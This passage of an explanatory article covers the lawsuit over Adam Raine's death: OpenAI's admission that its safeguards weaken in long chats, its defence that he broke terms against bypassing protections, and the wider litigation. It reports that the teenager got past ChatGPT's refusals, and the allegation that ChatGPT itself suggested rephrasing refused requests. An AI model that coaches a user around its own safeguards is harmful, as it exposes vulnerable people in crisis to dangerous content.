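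OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In its formal answer that November, it denied having caused Adam's death and attributed the harm partly to misuse of the product. It said that its terms of use require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass protective measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

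Both sides agree that the teenager got past refusals, but they disagree about what follows from it. A rule against circumvention may matter for legal responsibility, but it doesn't work as a safeguard, because a teenager in crisis is unlikely to stop over the terms of use. If ChatGPT did suggest how to rephrase a refused request, it is also hard to call following that suggestion an attack on the system. Neither curiosity nor ordinary content-seeking adequately describes what someone in crisis is doing.

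The public can't yet check either account. The complaint quotes selected messages, and OpenAI, which says they need more context, gave the court the transcripts under seal. Even if every allegation proves true, the case would show that the safeguards can fail in this way but not how often. Counting lawsuits wouldn't show the failure rate either, because the count would include only families who found the conversations and decided to sue.

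The case is still in progress. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported a new claim over the death of a 15-year-old, one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), the San Francisco proceedings have not yet settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths.
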